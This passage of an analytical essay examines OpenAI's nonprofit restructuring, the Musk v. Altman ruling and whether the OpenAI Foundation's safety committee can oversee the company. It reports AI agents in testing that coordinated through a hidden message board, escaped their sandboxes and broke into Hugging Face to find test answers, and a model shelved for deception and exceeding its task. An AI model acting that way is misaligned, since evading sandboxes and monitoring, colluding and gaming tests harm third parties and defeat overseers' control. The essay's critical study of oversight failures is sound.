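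The Foundation has a reasonable excuse for now, since nearly all its wealth is in shares that do not trade on a stock market. A listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would make them easier to sell. The Foundation's Class N shares would still let it appoint the board after selling, but the other shareholders could more easily assemble the votes to remove a director. New investment is already reducing the Foundation's percentage. If the whole $122 billion raised in March paid for new shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, though that was worth around $190 billion at the new valuation.

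Reich defends foundations partly because they can ignore the market and pay for slow experiments that may fail. That defence applies poorly to the OpenAI Foundation as long as its wealth depends on one company's share price. The Hershey trustees tried to escape a similar dependence in 2002.

The charity may also pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. The programme may be worthwhile, but if OpenAI's company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's grant saved shareholders money.

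### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI's leaders in federal court in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. His main claim was that they had breached a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit purpose for which he had given OpenAI money, about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited unfairly as a result, and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

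OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they argued his donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, and that they repeatedly mentioned that the nonprofit's stake was now worth roughly $200 billion.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury deliberated for less than two hours, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed that he had missed the deadline, which Fortune (2026) gives as three years, and dismissed both claims. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the claim for breach of trust, according to Local News Matters. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal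 to the Ninth Circuit.

Even if the jury had reached the merits, the size of the Foundation's stake would not have settled the case, because directors can breach their duty while making a charity rich if they do it by giving up something its purpose required. Musk's lawsuit left open whether OpenAI's directors did so. Bonta and Jennings, the two officials best placed to raise the question again, have agreed not to object to the restructuring, though they can still enforce the conditions they obtained in return.

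## After the restructuring: can a nonprofit hold a frontier lab accountable?

After the 2025 settlement, the OpenAI Foundation's strongest powers were over safety and security, and events in the next twelve months gave it good reason to use them. Reich has worked on a different kind of oversight, by governments and outside experts.

### Reich on overseeing AI companies

Reich made a case against self-regulation in *System Error* (2021), which he wrote with his Stanford colleagues Mehran Sahami, a computer scientist, and Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist. They argue that engineers learn to optimise whatever goal a company sets them, and seldom ask whether the goal is worth pursuing or whom it might harm. For example, a video site that maximises viewing time can hit its target and still make public debate worse. They see choosing between such values as a job for democratic politics, and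 think a company that profits from one answer shouldn't settle the matter for everyone else.

Reich had also worked on oversight inside government, as a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, before he complained about AI's weak professional norms in March 2025.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to set up independent oversight of AI companies and an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models. Reich is one of four experts advising on it. According to Pinney, Reich said he wanted to speed up the science of testing AI and build "robust frameworks of independent assessment and oversight". He also described states as "laboratories of democracy", where different policies can be tried. This is close to his discovery argument for foundations, except that the people running a state's experiments are accountable to voters.

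Even in October, when he discussed what OpenAI's agents had done, Reich did not say whether the nonprofit form works. His remarks commit him to the view that someone independent should assess AI systems, and that keeping people safe is "one of the oldest and most important purposes of government". Both could be true even if the Foundation did its job well. The only idea they are hard to reconcile with is that a good enough board makes outside oversight unnecessary.

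### The Hugging Face incident

Reich's example was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They ran inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers with restricted internet access, and OpenAI intended each agent to work separately.

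OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May, when agents began leaving one another messages on a shared server and then found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board. The company rebuilt the server, which unintentionally wiped the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and that weekend they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

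Not For Private Gain reported in September that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

Reich called an escape-proof sandbox a "band-aid" and said that better measurement of AI systems and better tools for policymakers would do more good. He is right that the sandbox was a fragile defence, since OpenAI had tested it and the agents still got out through flaws nobody knew about. But much of the failure was managerial. On 27 June staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not turned it on for these tests. The company found that the software's current version would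 have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better measurement would not have fixed either mistake, but an overseer might have by asking whether the monitoring covered internal tests.

### What the safety committee did

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be that overseer. It is not public whether the committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and that the committee was overseeing the company's review. A spokesperson also told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the review.

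OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible from use and tightened its sandboxes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had also paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's August account of these measures does not mention the committee. The Foundation was informed and had some part in the review, but there is no public evidence that it ordered anything.

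The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's best-known power is to halt releases, which doesn't help when a model causes harm during internal testing. Its remit also covers development, so it could have demanded stricter rules for internal tests, but it would have needed to know how the company ran them.

The best evidence that this committee of part-time directors works comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no pushback. But the dates and reasons are not public, and the restructuring may deserve little of the credit. Kolter told reporters in 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (Fortune, 2025).

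The committee's part in OpenAI's most prominent safety decision of the year is also unclear. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, blamed the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authority and of reporting what it had done. The committee may have asked for the decision, approved it or only heard about it. The committee exists to secure decisions like this one, but a company's own safety staff could make the same decision without a nonprofit.

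### Two boards with mostly the same people

The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's grew in July 2026, when David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both. Not For Private Gain noted that each runs a company that is a big enough customer to feature on OpenAI's website.

On 9 September, about six weeks before the settlement's deadline, the Foundation named Paul Christiano as its second director with no seat on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, which Reich advised. The Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

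Christiano is a serious choice, since few people know more about the technical problem. Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who co-wrote the April 2025 letter, had told 80,000 Hours that the committee's success would depend a lot on who its members were. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The safety committee had four members in November 2025, including Kolter. Unless the other three have changed, directors with seats on both boards outnumber Kolter and Christiano on the committee three to two.

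The legal conflict is narrower than it looks from those numbers, because the company's directors must also put the mission first on safety and security. The conflict matters more in business decisions, such as how fast the company should grow. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the settlement, cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo hold shares. D'Angelo was one of the safety committee's four original members. Buying chips is not a safety decision, but a director who holds shares in the supplier has some reason to favour rapid expansion.

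The committee also seems to lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone oversees the company full-time, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", a description that omits its power to stop a model's release. OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups. *OpenAI Report Card* places the team's dissolution just before the Hugging Face attack, whereas the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) places it afterwards.

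*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Not For Private Gain, whose authors include Whitmer, is more cautious. Its September review rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first on safety. It could only presume compliance with several other conditions because OpenAI had published nothing about them. For Reich's purposes, this secrecy may be a worse sign than any single rating, because he can defend a body that isn't accountable to voters or markets only if the public can eventually judge its work.

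*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and treats the year's events as proof that OpenAI was never likely to put its mission ahead of profit. The membership of OpenAI's boards does overlap, but no public evidence shows that this caused the safety failures. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, and no charity controls either company. The incidents reveal more about how the industry tests its models than about who sits on OpenAI's boards.

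### Directors who answer to nobody

Whitmer fears that the committee will do too little, but Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors like these may also do too much. They call such directors "agents without principals" because the directors act on society's behalf but society can't dismiss them. A company also can't pay them for results, since there is no agreed measure of how much it has benefited humanity.

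Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the firm selling its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

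Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the board's firing of Altman nearly destroyed the company and some of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors. This second case is weaker because OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, whoever builds it, so a safety-minded researcher who starts another lab may still be serving that mission. The 2023 directors were also much less insulated in practice than on paper. They acknowledge having only two examples of directors whom investors cannot dismiss, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

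Like Reich, Fried and Reiter worry about people who hold power without answering to anybody, but they define accountability as investors' ability to replace the directors. They think Anthropic reduced the risk by letting a large majority of its stockholders dismiss the people who guard its mission. On Reich's theory of philanthropy, this would make the guardians answerable to the wrong people, because investors are also a private group and may want exactly what the guardians are there to prevent. Fried and Reiter concede that giving stockholders this power weakens the guardians' ability to protect society, and say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society overall.

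Their point about competition is harder to answer. If one lab's directors give up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, a lab without such directors can take it. Even a perfect committee at OpenAI would have no power over Google or Meta. This is a strong reason to prefer rules that bind every lab, even if OpenAI's directors are neither weak nor conflicted.

### Making a mission enforceable

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. Lévesque argues that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest, because building AI costs so much that they have to keep investors happy.

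The claim is a little too sweeping. OpenAI accepted delays and considerable cost when it paused training, and it gave up a planned launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But customers don't want a deceptive model either, especially from a company preparing to sell shares to the public. A clearer test would be a model that customers loved but the safety committee thought too dangerous to sell.

If Lévesque is broadly right, the mission depends on someone outside the company being able to enforce it. The attorneys general can sue if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them. Whitmer also sees a role for shareholders. A group holding at least 2% of the shares could sue on the company's behalf, arguing that its directors had sacrificed safety for profit. That stake is worth about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and its holders would be asking a court to make their own investment less profitable.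 Delaware law lowers the threshold to $2 million of shares once a company is listed on a stock market, so a listing would let many more people bring such a suit.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, penalizes developers that break their own published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI wrote a new framework in May 2026 to comply with the law, and that it promises less than the company's older, voluntary one. The old framework committed OpenAI to working with outside testers, but under the new one OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The new framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, though the Hugging Face attack came from one it used only internally. Because holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less, the law strengthens Reich's case for independent assessment, provided that outsiders also set the standard.

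### Whether governments are up to it

Fried and Reiter grant that government has "limited ability to regulate this quickly evolving technology". If officials lack the skill or will to oversee AI companies, Reich's alternative could be worse than an imperfect board.

The doubts about officials' will are reasonable. Ten days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman that he looked forward to working with industry on the problem. Others have been tougher. The California attorney general's office is investigating the attack, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries came after the damage, but officials can use them to compel answers that Not For Private Gain can only request.

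Political priorities also change. The federal institute Reich advised dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2013 he defended foundations partly because politicians can't easily interfere with them, and the same reasoning counts against leaving AI safety to government alone. State action, which also interests him, partly addresses this problem because California can act when the federal government loses interest.

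Reich wants to address the shortage of skill by improving the science of testing and bringing technical people into policymaking. Governments need not employ all the experts themselves. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack and published their own report. They did this after the attack and by arrangement with OpenAI, but a government could make such inspections compulsory and hold them earlier. However, few people are qualified to do this work. Christiano, who has joined the Foundation, remains a senior adviser at the federal centre but will now recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The government has therefore lost his help with the kind of testing Reich wants it to do better.

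The restructuring is the best evidence against the charge that officials are helpless. Two state attorneys general hired their own financial advisers and won 20 concessions from one of the world's most valuable private companies. They had this leverage because OpenAI contained a charity. No attorney general has the same power to hold Google to its promise to benefit humanity. Reich could value the nonprofit form even if he thought little of its directors, because it gives a public official grounds to intervene. Kathleen Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", a remark Not For Private Gain quoted in its first update on the settlement. The Hugging Face attack gives both offices a reason to find out what the safety committee knew and when.
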